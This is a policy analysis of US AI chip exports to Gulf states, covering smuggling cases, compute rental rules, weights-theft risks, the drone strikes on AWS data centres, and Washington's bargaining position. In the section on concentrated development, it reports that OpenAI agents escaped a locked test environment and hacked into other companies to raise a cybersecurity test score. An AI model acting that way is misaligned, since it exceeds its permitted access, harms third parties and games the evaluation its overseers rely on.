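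*Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times, quotes a defendant in a Taiwanese case who wrote, "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift, electric preferred." The message casts doubt on an earlier argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company's newest systems were too heavy to smuggle.

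| Case | Alleged scale | Places on the route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510 million to $2.5 billion, depending on the report | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | GZERO Media; Reuters |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | Over $800 million of equipment delivered after Nvidia had blocked the company; unclear how much went to China | Singapore and Malaysia | The Business Times |
| Orders in Thai companies' names | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips | Thailand | Justice Department |
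| Texas ring | $160 million of chips | United States and Hong Kong | GZERO Media |
| Taiwanese indictment | 74 servers worth nearly $40 million | Taiwan and Hong Kong | The Business Times |
| Florida front company | 400 older A100 chips shipped | United States, Thailand and Malaysia | Fortune |

Partner states are on these routes, but that doesn't mean their governments helped. Taiwan brought one of the cases, and police in Singapore questioned Megaspeed's chair and then confiscated her passport.

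None of the six cases involves the Gulf, but this is limited evidence that chips are not smuggled through it. At the price per server in the Taiwanese case, $2.5 billion would buy about 4,600 servers. If each held eight GPUs, a common design, they would amount to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) gives its range as 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even so, most of the smuggled chips probably travelled by routes that no prosecutor has described.

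The Gulf's biggest buyers have also had little time in which to lose any chips. On 6 May 2026 Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that G42 had not yet received any of the chips promised to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). The exact date is doubtful, because the article puts the UAE in the wrong export group and the Emirati ambassador said the same month that a first batch had arrived, but most of the chips in the Gulf are clearly very new.

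A better reason to expect little smuggling from a site like Stargate UAE is that OpenAI is due to use the chips there and would soon notice if racks of them disappeared. A trading company or a small cloud firm has no such customer to notice missing chips.

The safeguards were weak at first but are getting stricter. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but often leaves these checks to local salespeople, who have a reason to approve the sale. Only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance worldwide. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require buyers outside the United States to run previously optional software that identifies where a server is.

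EnterpriseAM reports that BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told the newsletter that it isn't clear whether Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement.

A site in the United States would be only somewhat safer. Two of the cases in the table began there, and the alleged ringleader in the largest case helped found an American company. The Wire China describes what appears to be the Texas ring as an attempt to smuggle about 7,000 chips from inside the country. The main advantage of an American site is that US agents can search the building and arrest people without asking another government.

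The damage from chip theft also depends on the type of chip. The Trump administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a House committee. Smuggled H200s therefore add less to what China can get than they once did. Diverted GB300s would do more damage because Washington still won't license them for China.

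### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't possess. As the United States tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there served Chinese customers who apparently could rent chips legally but could not buy them.

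The November 2026 rule lets a data centre supply Chinese companies with computing capacity equal to about 750 H100s before its suppliers need a licence. That many chips, running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, could do about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than SK Telecom used to train A.X K1.

Holland & Knight point out that sites that work as one pool count as a single data centre, so a company can't stay below the limit by splitting a large training run between them. It could still run smaller jobs at several unconnected sites. Chips used only to recommend products or content are also exempt if the required report is filed.

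The rule also covers a customer outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company. Its weakness is that a chip exporter must rely on what the data centre's operator knows about its customers, which may be only what those customers have told it.

In the Gulf, renting is a more plausible way for Chinese companies to get access to advanced chips than smuggling, because Humain and other data centre owners need tenants to pay for their buildings. No Chinese company is publicly known to have trained a frontier model there, and the largest known tenants are American. If Humain builds several gigawatts of capacity and struggles to fill it, it will have more reason to accept a customer without asking who is behind it.

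The comparison with the United States is unclear. The November rule applies to exported chips, so an American company renting out chips that stay in the United States may not need a licence under it. WilmerHale describe the new authority as covering remote access that non-US companies provide. American investigators would get customer records more easily from a domestic site, but the rule places more restrictions on a foreign one.

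### What it takes to steal a model

To serve a model from Abu Dhabi, a developer has to put a complete copy of the weights there and load them into the chips' memory. The developer could instead keep the weights in the United States and send answers to Emirati customers over an undersea cable. A local copy gives faster replies and keeps customers' data in the country, but it also adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

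Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fit on a single large solid-state drive and take about 37 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A developer can make copying much harder by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights, which is practical because a model's written answers are tiny by comparison. At one megabit a second, copying would take around 260 days. This limit would not stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a drive.

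Encryption helps protect weights on stolen drives, because the files are useless without the key. But the chips have to read the weights while the model runs, so the weights are most exposed then. Some processors can encrypt data in memory, which makes it harder for server administrators to read. A determined state with physical possession of the hardware, good engineers and plenty of time would still have a better chance of extracting the weights than a remote hacker.

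An Emirati company is building the Stargate UAE data centre, and another will probably own the chips that OpenAI uses there. Emirati staff and contractors are therefore likely to have some physical access, if only to maintain the power and cooling. OpenAI could still keep administrative access, meaning control of the servers' software, for its own employees. Jesse Marks of Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. How much they can see in practice depends on who holds the administrator accounts and encryption keys.

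The published US–UAE terms leave most security arrangements unspecified, including who may enter the server halls, who vets the staff and who holds the keys. The Commerce Department's announcement did not set out the security conditions on G42's 2025 chip approval, and G42's planned assurance framework is mainly about keeping the hardware and its computing power away from China.

Washington has also removed its export control on closed model weights above a certain scale, which the diffusion framework had introduced, at least on paper. Holland & Knight report that the November rule deleted this control, along with the scheme for approving foreign data centres that met security conditions. No standing export rule now applies specifically to frontier weights, though Washington can still send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

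No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model from a Gulf data centre. The opportunity probably exists already, because Microsoft says its chips in the UAE provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A well-run theft could remain secret, since the owner would still have its copy.

A stolen model would be most valuable until open-weight models caught up with it. At the current lag, that would take about four months, or six to seven for cyber capabilities. Having the model that much earlier would be serious if it could break into well-defended networks, but much less so if it were mainly better at writing reports.

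Hackers and bribed employees are a threat at American sites too, but a site abroad is also exposed to the host state, which has authority over the building, the local staff and the police who would investigate. In Abu Dhabi the national security adviser also controls the company that runs the project. If he wanted a copy of the weights, OpenAI would have to rely mainly on its own technical protections and on his reluctance to lose American chips.

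### G42's and Saudi Arabia's Chinese ties

A host country's ties to China could make theft and diversion easier. Chinese equipment in the same network might give an intruder a way in, and staff or business partners with links to China could pass on what they know. This concern led the US government to press G42 to cut ties with Huawei and ByteDance, which it did in 2024.

Microsoft then invested in G42 in April of that year. Besides its stake and board seat, Microsoft got a binding agreement on security and responsible use, backed by assurances to both governments. Outsiders have seen little of the detailed terms, so they can't easily tell how Microsoft could detect or punish a breach. A board member learns about a company's strategy and major contracts but wouldn't normally see who had logged in to a server. Microsoft is also a less than ideal inspector because it has a financial interest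 in G42's success.

The divestment was a real concession, but it covered only one company. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala, two of the emirate's state funds, still invest in China. Mubadala also helped G42 create MGX (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*), the fund that holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The Abu Dhabi funds' investments in Chinese companies are probably less worrying than Huawei equipment in a data centre. Owning shares in a Chinese company doesn't give China a copy of an American model, and neither does MGX's small stake in an American developer. Beijing could threaten the funds' Chinese investments to get a favour from Abu Dhabi, but Washington can make the much larger threat of withholding chips.

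Saudi Arabia has kept a more direct tie to China. Huawei Cloud has operated there since September 2023, so Saudi organisations can buy computing from Huawei as well as from Humain. Even if the two businesses run separate machines, they could share customers, telecoms links and former employees. There is no public evidence that American technology has leaked this way. Park told EnterpriseAM that both Gulf states have drawn attention in Congress over China, and that Washington has not formally stated that it favours either of them on those grounds.

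Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin argue in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that the Gulf states are still hedging between the United States and China. That seems right for Saudi Arabia and the funds, but it is harder to argue for G42, which may be about to become an American company.

American companies also have Chinese ties, and being based in the US does not guarantee that they will be careful. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list in the summer of 2025, but shipping records show that hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment reached Megaspeed in the following eight months. US investigators can still demand documents from American companies, and Congress was able to summon Huang to testify, but neither can be sure of getting documents or testimony from Sheikh Tahnoun.

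### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel launched their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Starting early the next day, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain by landing nearby. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, this may have been the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

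Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack and said the Bahrain site helped provide intelligence to the US military. The American armed forces do use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, though it isn't public whether the strikes affected them.

Amazon reported structural damage and loss of power, and in places the water used to put out fires did further damage. Three large Emirati banks and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan reported outages, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem also went down.

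Amazon divides each of its regions into "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone* reports that Amazon later said the damage was more than its systems "are designed to withstand".

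On 30 April Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it announced that some of the losses were permanent:

- In Bahrain, it could not restore any data or resources that customers had kept only in that region.
- In the UAE, it could not restore what customers had kept only in one of the three zones. Work on the other two was continuing.

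Most customers had already moved, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). After the first strikes, Amazon had told them to leave, so the permanent losses fell mainly on those who hadn't managed to move or had no backup elsewhere.

An AI developer could lose less data than those customers but much more equipment. It can keep copies of its weights in several countries, including copies saved during a training run, and restart from the latest one. But a successful strike could put most of a 200 MW site and its contents out of use, and the developer would then have to find spare chips elsewhere or wait for new ones. At Bernstein's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, such a site and its contents would cost about $7 billion.

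### Building under fire

The war has changed the design of Gulf projects more than their number. Besides spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, the UAE is considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and drone and missile interceptors, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, which cites Reuters.

Security consultants told Forbes that advanced protection can account for up to 5% of construction costs, EnterpriseAM reports. Even 5% of Stargate UAE's full $30 billion price, which includes chips, would be $1.5 billion. The consultants' figure probably doesn't include air defences, which a state might pay for separately.

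A bunker also doesn't protect everything a data centre needs. Before the war, CSIS pointed to the vulnerability of power supplies and of the undersea cables that pass Yemen. Cuts to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthi movement denied responsibility, and a ship's anchor can cause the same damage. Cable cuts affect service to users abroad more than training, which can continue inside the data centre.

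Alexander finished a largely optimistic paper on Gulf AI in late February and had to revise it because of the war, but he still expects the region to be prominent in AI. Soliman cites Ukraine as proof that a country can build computing infrastructure under attack. Ukraine has shown that services can survive, but keeping government websites running is a much smaller task than protecting a gigawatt of scarce chips in a few large buildings.

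The risk that a Gulf location most clearly increases is drone or missile attack. An American data centre can lose power, flood or be sabotaged, but it is out of range of Iran's short-range drones. Japan and South Korea also have hostile neighbours with missiles, while the exposure of Mistral's site near Paris is much closer to that of an American one.

### If the host took the data centre

A host government could stop a data centre more easily than by bombing it. Because it controls the police, the electricity supply and the borders, it could cut the power, expel the American staff or put its own people in charge. The UAE might not need to confiscate the chips at Stargate, since G42 will probably own them and the government could make G42 break its contract with OpenAI. To take the chips in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia would have to confiscate them from Amazon.

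No Gulf state is known to have seized an AI data centre. The nearest regional precedent is Saudi Arabia's takeover of Aramco from its American owners, in stages between 1973 and 1980, though it paid them and kept good relations with Washington. A state would gain less from seizing a cluster of AI chips than from seizing an oil field, because the chips lose much of their value within a few years while an oil field can produce for decades.

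The gain could still be large at first, because even the first 200 MW of Stargate could train a much larger model than any Emirati team has attempted. But the UAE has no experience of such runs, so it would find it easier to run existing open-weight models for its government, army or police. CSIS notes that Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI to analyse footage from thousands of cameras.

For Washington, the worst use of the cluster might be renting all of it to Chinese developers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the roughly 253,000 expected in Stargate's first 200 MW would increase that total by about an eighth. Washington would surely retaliate by blocking shipments of new chips, but the existing ones would keep working.

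The developer has more control over its weights. It could delete them remotely or withdraw the encryption keys, which might take minutes if it had any warning. A host that planned the takeover well would cut the outside connection first. To guard against that, the developer could set the servers to erase the weights automatically if they lost contact with it, though a broken cable would also trigger the erasure.

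A host country can also make a legal promise not to enter a data centre. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. Saudi and Emirati proposals for "digital embassies" would similarly let foreign governments and companies keep their data and systems under their own laws. Such a promise works well between two EU members that are both subject to higher courts. It would offer much less protection during a breakdown in relations that might lead a Gulf government to seize a data centre.

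No foreign government could do any of this in the United States. An American developer's own government can still interfere with its property, as the June order to Anthropic showed. A site in Abu Dhabi exposes the developer to a second government with that kind of power, and Washington faces the added risk that this government might use the chips against American interests.

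## How partner investment changes Washington's bargaining position

A Gulf government is much more likely to ask Washington for better terms than to seize a data centre, and it now has more to offer in return. Washington still has the legal power to refuse new chips, tighten the terms of sale, cut off access to American models or try to move computing capacity back to the United States. But Gulf investment could give Washington more to lose by doing so, as could American companies' own data centres in the Gulf, the UAE's part in the war against Iran, and the possibility that Gulf states would buy from China instead.

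### What Gulf funds own in American laboratories

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI fund, has invested in the rival developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM. Other known backers include the Qatar Investment Authority and investment vehicles linked to Mubadala and IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate.

Anthropic went public on 19 November. The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) puts MGX's paper profit at about $20 billion, or 1.3% of that valuation. Allowing for what MGX paid, it probably owns 1–2% of the company.

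The exact size of Gulf investors' stakes in Anthropic isn't public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing companies make before listing, is dated 26 October and names no Gulf shareholder. According to EnterpriseAM, this is because none of them holds the 5% that would require disclosure. At the listing price, a fund could own almost $75 billion of Anthropic without appearing in the filing.

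These shares carry little control. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a special share, held jointly by the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust run by five people with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but another class, held largely by "strategic partners", has almost no voting rights. It is unclear which kind MGX owns, but at best it has roughly 1% of the votes. There is no public sign that it has a veto or a board seat at OpenAI or xAI either.

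MGX's stake in Anthropic did not protect Emirati users' access. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut them off along with all other foreigners, four months after MGX co-led the company's funding round.

MGX could threaten to sell its Anthropic shares, but Anthropic would keep the money it has already raised, and a sale large enough to lower the share price would also hurt MGX. A fund has more influence before it invests, when the developer still needs money. Even that influence has shrunk at Anthropic, which raised 2.7 times as much on the stock market as in the February round.

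EnterpriseAM argues more broadly that the UAE has influence because AI companies are largely responsible for keeping the American stock market up, which gives Washington a reason not to upset a big investor in them. That may make officials more cautious, but the size of the November listing suggests that plenty of other investors are willing to buy.

### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Calabrese's 2025 analysis, *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis*, identifies one specific part of this, $25 billion for data centres and clean energy, which is less than 2% of the total.

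The pledge is a weaker source of influence than its size suggests. The UAE would be buying assets it expects to profit from, and it would probably have bought some of them anyway. Abu Dhabi's funds have to invest their oil income somewhere, and few other countries have markets large enough to take it.

The UAE could still slow its spending without formally breaking its investment pledge, and the slowdown would embarrass a president who has advertised the pledge. According to EnterpriseAM, one reading of G42's April 2027 deadline is that Washington wants to tie renewal of the company's chip access to the wider economic relationship, including the pledge. If so, Washington is using chips to get investment at least as much as the UAE is using investment to get chips.

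### Wartime support and the July 2026 rule

The rule that moved the UAE into Washington's most favoured export group is the best test of what a partner can get. According to its text in the Federal Register, the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. The text also describes the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a source of over $1 trillion of investment, but does not break down that figure.

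According to the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials had been lobbying for chips since the last two years of the Biden administration. After the war began, they went directly to the White House to ask for a better export status. They pointed to India, which got easier trade terms after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016, a title the UAE has held since September 2024. People familiar with the talks told the newspaper that the Emiratis got a better reception this time.

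The order of events suggests the military support made a difference. G42 got its first large chip approval in November 2025, when the UAE could already offer money and sites. The standing exemption came only after the UAE had fought alongside the United States. The Saudi company Humain got an approval of the same size in 2025, but Saudi Arabia has received no such exemption. June Park, the political economist quoted earlier, told EnterpriseAM that defence ties and a clearer record of compliance help explain the gap.

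But wartime support is hard to use as leverage more than once. The UAE first lobbied against the war and joined in after Iranian drones hit its territory, so it was partly defending itself. It can't easily withdraw help it has already given, and American gratitude may fade. Military bases are a more lasting source of influence, and EnterpriseAM reports that they have become more important since the war began. The UAE relies on American security commitments, though, so restricting use of the bases over a dispute about chips would be a serious risk.

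The UAE's influence got it better terms, but Washington kept a good deal of control over the UAE's chips, since G42's exemption will expire by default and most other Emirati companies still need licences.

### The World Liberty Financial deal

Critics point to the Trump family's financial ties to Abu Dhabi as another explanation for the UAE's success. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Abu Dhabi company Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, backed Aryam. The president later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake, according to Hindustan Times.

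MGX also has a link to World Liberty. It paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty and meant to be worth one dollar. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that the July rule includes a sentence promising favourable treatment of MGX's chip applications. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

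The alleged conflict of interest is that a foreign official invested in the president's family business, and the president's government then let that official's company get chips. At a House hearing in July, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives.

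The White House denies any conflict of interest. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said neither Trump nor his envoy Steve Witkoff, the company's other co-founder emeritus, was involved in the deal. He called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false".

The public evidence shows a motive and a suggestive sequence of events, but it doesn't show an exchange. The war is a separate and fairly convincing explanation for the UAE's better status in July 2026, but it can't explain the chip agreement of May 2025 or G42's first large approval that November. However, Humain was approved for just as many chips on the same day as G42, and Saudi Arabia isn't known to have bought into World Liberty. The sentence about MGX is harder to attribute to the war, since MGX is an investment fund. But MGX does invest in data centres, and the sentence commits BIS only to reviewing its applications favourably.

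Before the November midterm elections, Democrats said they would investigate if they won control of Congress. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, posted on 25 November that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more about the deal. Congress doesn't appear to have taken formal action on it between the elections and early December. The newly elected members don't take their seats until January 2027.

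A court may address the question first. On 22 October a shareholder of Circle, a competitor of World Liberty, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He alleges that the Aryam and MGX transactions broke the Constitution's ban on officials accepting payments from foreign states. Circle says it didn't initiate or authorise the lawsuit.

If the critics are right, the deal has made this president less willing to refuse the UAE, but it hasn't limited what a later president could do. It may also make the UAE's position less secure, because a new administration could treat the July terms as the result of corruption. Mohammed Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute, told EnterpriseAM that the conversation might change under a Democratic House but that he found a complete reversal hard to imagine.

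### Do exported chips leave American developers short?

Some critics worry more about the chips than about the money. They argue that if American developers can't get enough chips, each one sent to the Gulf is one fewer for a laboratory at home. BIS disagrees, saying in the July rule that the UAE's new access will not compromise the building of American digital infrastructure, but it gives no figures.

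The chip quantities are significant but not huge. IBTimes UK cites earlier reports of a plan to let the UAE buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42. If these were all GB300-class processors, they would be equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone would match that total in about eight weeks and G42's share in about 11 days.

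Most of these chips would also go to American companies. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is due to use even the chips that G42 owns, so an American developer would still have their computing power, though in a riskier location. The critics' argument applies much better to chips that Emirati developers or other foreign customers use.

Chips kept in the United States also need data centres to run in, but American developers can wait years for a grid connection, and local opposition is growing. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that resistance to data centres had become "more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions". TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company has most of its data centres in the United States and is expanding abroad partly to reduce that dependence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in justifying the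 expansion, but it also has legal reasons not to invent risks in a filing.

Calabrese argues that Gulf energy could relieve this bottleneck. He cites BloombergNEF's estimate that AI data centres used about 3.5% of American electricity in 2024, a share it expects to more than double by 2035. He also cites Deloitte's projection that their demand could grow more than thirtyfold over roughly the same period. The two forecasts can't refer to the same quantity, because thirty times 3.5% is more than all the electricity the country used in 2024. Even the lower forecast implies a lot of new demand.

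The evidence for a chip shortage dates from 2025, when Epoch AI identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks in chip production. In 2026 Anthropic was renting capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, which suggests that Anthropic was short of working data centres. The cause could have been too few chips, too little power or both.

Waiting for power is also expensive, because AI chips improve so quickly that a processor left in a warehouse for a year loses about a third of its value relative to new ones. If a chip would otherwise wait a long time for power in the United States, sending it to a finished building in Abu Dhabi deprives American developers of very little computing power. The critics have a much better case if a powered building is ready in Texas.

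The critics argue that exports deprive American laboratories of chips, while the usual commercial objection to export controls is that Nvidia would lose sales. These arguments also weaken each other. If chips are that scarce, Nvidia could sell American customers the chips that Washington stops it from exporting, and would lose little. But if Nvidia would lose those sales, American buyers weren't short of chips.

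The evidence suggests that chip exports to American-run sites in the Gulf currently take little away from American developers. That could change if the United States solves its electricity supply problem faster than the industry expands chip production.

### Who depends more on whom?

American companies have growing interests in the Gulf. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026). OpenAI is relying on Stargate UAE for part of its future capacity, and Amazon plans a large installation in Riyadh. These companies don't want Washington to cut off their sites, so the Gulf governments have influential American businesses on their side. EnterpriseAM describes two of G42's shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, as useful allies for the company in Washington.

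Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, expected the July rule easing exports to create revenue opportunities for American technology firms. The rule also spared Microsoft and OpenAI a licensing process that could take months.

The dependence is still modest. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would equal about 1.5% of the latest world total and less than half of what any of the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. Losing the site would hurt OpenAI, but it wouldn't stop frontier development in the United States.

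By 2028 the full gigawatt could provide five times as much, or about 1.27 million H100-equivalents, which is more than some of those developers used in total at the end of 2025. A threat to switch it off would matter a great deal to its main user, even if the rest of the industry had grown by then.

The UAE depends more heavily on the United States. Its new data centres run on American chips, and much of the software comes from American companies. Its funds have tens of billions of dollars invested in American AI companies, which would lose value in a serious dispute. Core42 is also putting more assets under American jurisdiction. In June it got $550 million in financing from HSBC, and it has leased 20 MW of capacity in Minneapolis in addition to its site in New York state.

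Soliman sees "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". Calabrese describes a similar argument among supporters of exports, who think sharing technology ties partners to American systems and standards. Their opponents fear leaks, spying and Gulf companies that might one day work against American interests. Both sides could be right at different times, since a partner whose data centres all run on Nvidia chips is easier to pressure this year, but its engineers may need less help in ten years.

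Bargaining power depends on which side could replace the other. An American developer with land, chips and a grid connection could build a gigawatt of data centre capacity at home in about two years. The UAE has no other source of chips that matches American suppliers in both quality and quantity.

China is the obvious alternative to US suppliers for a Gulf state. Calabrese recalls that Chinese companies used to offer Gulf governments complete digital packages at low prices, with fast delivery and few political conditions, while Washington mostly issued warnings. A Gulf ministry could still find such a package attractive for telecoms, cloud services or running an open-weight model. But China is itself short of advanced chips, so a threat to buy a frontier-scale cluster from Huawei would not be very credible. The threat would also lose most of its force if G42 became an American company.

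### What each option would now cost

| Washington's option | Effect of partner investment |
|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | Costlier, especially for the UAE |
| Tighten the terms | Almost unchanged |
| Withdraw access to models | Unchanged so far |
| Bring Emirati-owned chips to the United States | Closed without the UAE's consent |
| Bring American-owned chips home, or build the next sites there | Costlier |

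Washington could refuse G42 new chips with little legal difficulty. BIS could let the exemption lapse in April and then turn down the company's applications. Refusing the whole UAE would do more harm to US interests. At about $83,000 per processor, including the building, 500,000 processors a year represent around $41 billion of annual spending, much of it on American products. Nvidia might find other buyers for most of them, but OpenAI would find it harder to replace a half-built campus. Washington would also be acting against a country that had just fought alongside it. Refusing Saudi Arabia would do less harm, since it has no standing exemption to lose.

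Tightening the terms is more practical because both sides would keep most of what they want. Before renewing G42's exemption, BIS could ask for customer records or limits on how much computing power the company rents out. The exemption for UAE government agencies has no expiry date, so BIS would have to amend the rule to put new conditions on them. BIS could do that quickly, since the July rule took effect on the day it was released, without public consultation. Park expects the loosely defined arrangement with G42 to continue as long as Washington sees "commercial interest without evidence of risk".

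A new order withdrawing American models would be expensive for the developers that sell them and could push more partners to build their own, but this was already true before the Gulf funds bought shares. Their investment would make such an order significantly more damaging only if a developer came to depend on Gulf money for its next funding round, or on Gulf data centres to serve customers elsewhere.

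Moving capacity to the United States is the hardest option for chips that are already abroad. Washington can't order an Emirati company to ship its own processors to America. It could offer to buy them, but the UAE would have to agree. The UAE would also have to cooperate with any agreement to slow frontier development that covered those chips. Microsoft or Amazon could move its own servers, but the servers would generate no revenue in transit and would need a data centre with enough power when they arrived.

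A planned data centre is easier to redirect than an existing one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can block exports to a Gulf site before the chips leave, and a developer that hasn't started building loses little by choosing another location. Each building that an American company finishes in the Gulf makes it more expensive for the company to go elsewhere.

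## Policy choices between concentrated development and partner capacity

Washington still has enough bargaining power to decide how much AI capacity its partners get. Some people want very few frontier developers, because each new one is another to secure and to include in any agreement to slow down. Critics reply that this concentration gives one government too much power over its allies and may push them towards Chinese technology. Most proposed policies would give partners some computing capacity without creating another independent centre.

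### Fewer developers to secure

Anyone who trains a frontier model has to protect its weights from thieves. Suppose that each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A sixth developer with equally good security would raise this to 26%. If that developer were less experienced and had a 15% chance of a theft, the total would be 34%. These percentages are invented, and real risks overlap because developers use much of the same software. But the example shows that a newcomer with weaker security could add much more risk than one with good security.

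Having more developers also creates more chances for an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment. They hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers, so a country training its first frontier model could hardly count on doing better.

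The most extreme form of concentration would be a single government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which Washington takes control of all American work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to monopolise the supplies for large training runs, which would prevent private companies from training frontier models. Washington would have only one set of model weights to guard, but the safeguards against theft or a reckless official would all depend on one organisation. The project also couldn't stop partner states from using chips they already owned.

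### What another frontier state would do to a slowdown

Concentrating development might also make it easier to agree to slow down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

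The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each developer gains by continuing, regardless of what the others do. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said after the July break-ins that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but OpenAI would lose ground if it did so alone.

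If the United States and China agreed to pause training above a certain size, they would have to count chips, inspect large data centres and check each other's reports. If a third country could also train at the frontier, the pause would need its consent too, and the number of relationships to verify would rise from one to three, or to six with a fourth country.

The newcomer would also have different interests from the leaders. A country one year behind might refuse to pause AI development while the leaders stayed ahead. If the leaders paused and the newcomer continued at their previous pace, it would catch up in about a year, so they could not exempt it from the pause for long.

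This problem arises in full only if the partner is independent. If a partner could train frontier models but still needed American chips, Washington could withhold the next shipment until the partner joined the pause. Inspectors would have more laboratories to visit, but the partner would have little power to block the pause. No partner is close to independence, so supporters of concentrated development are worried about what today's investments might lead to.

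Data centres matter to a pause in frontier AI training even if nobody has trained a frontier model in them. A developer that had stopped training at home could secretly continue abroad, so inspectors would need access to the big campuses in the Gulf. Partner governments would therefore have to agree to inspections even if every frontier developer were American or Chinese.

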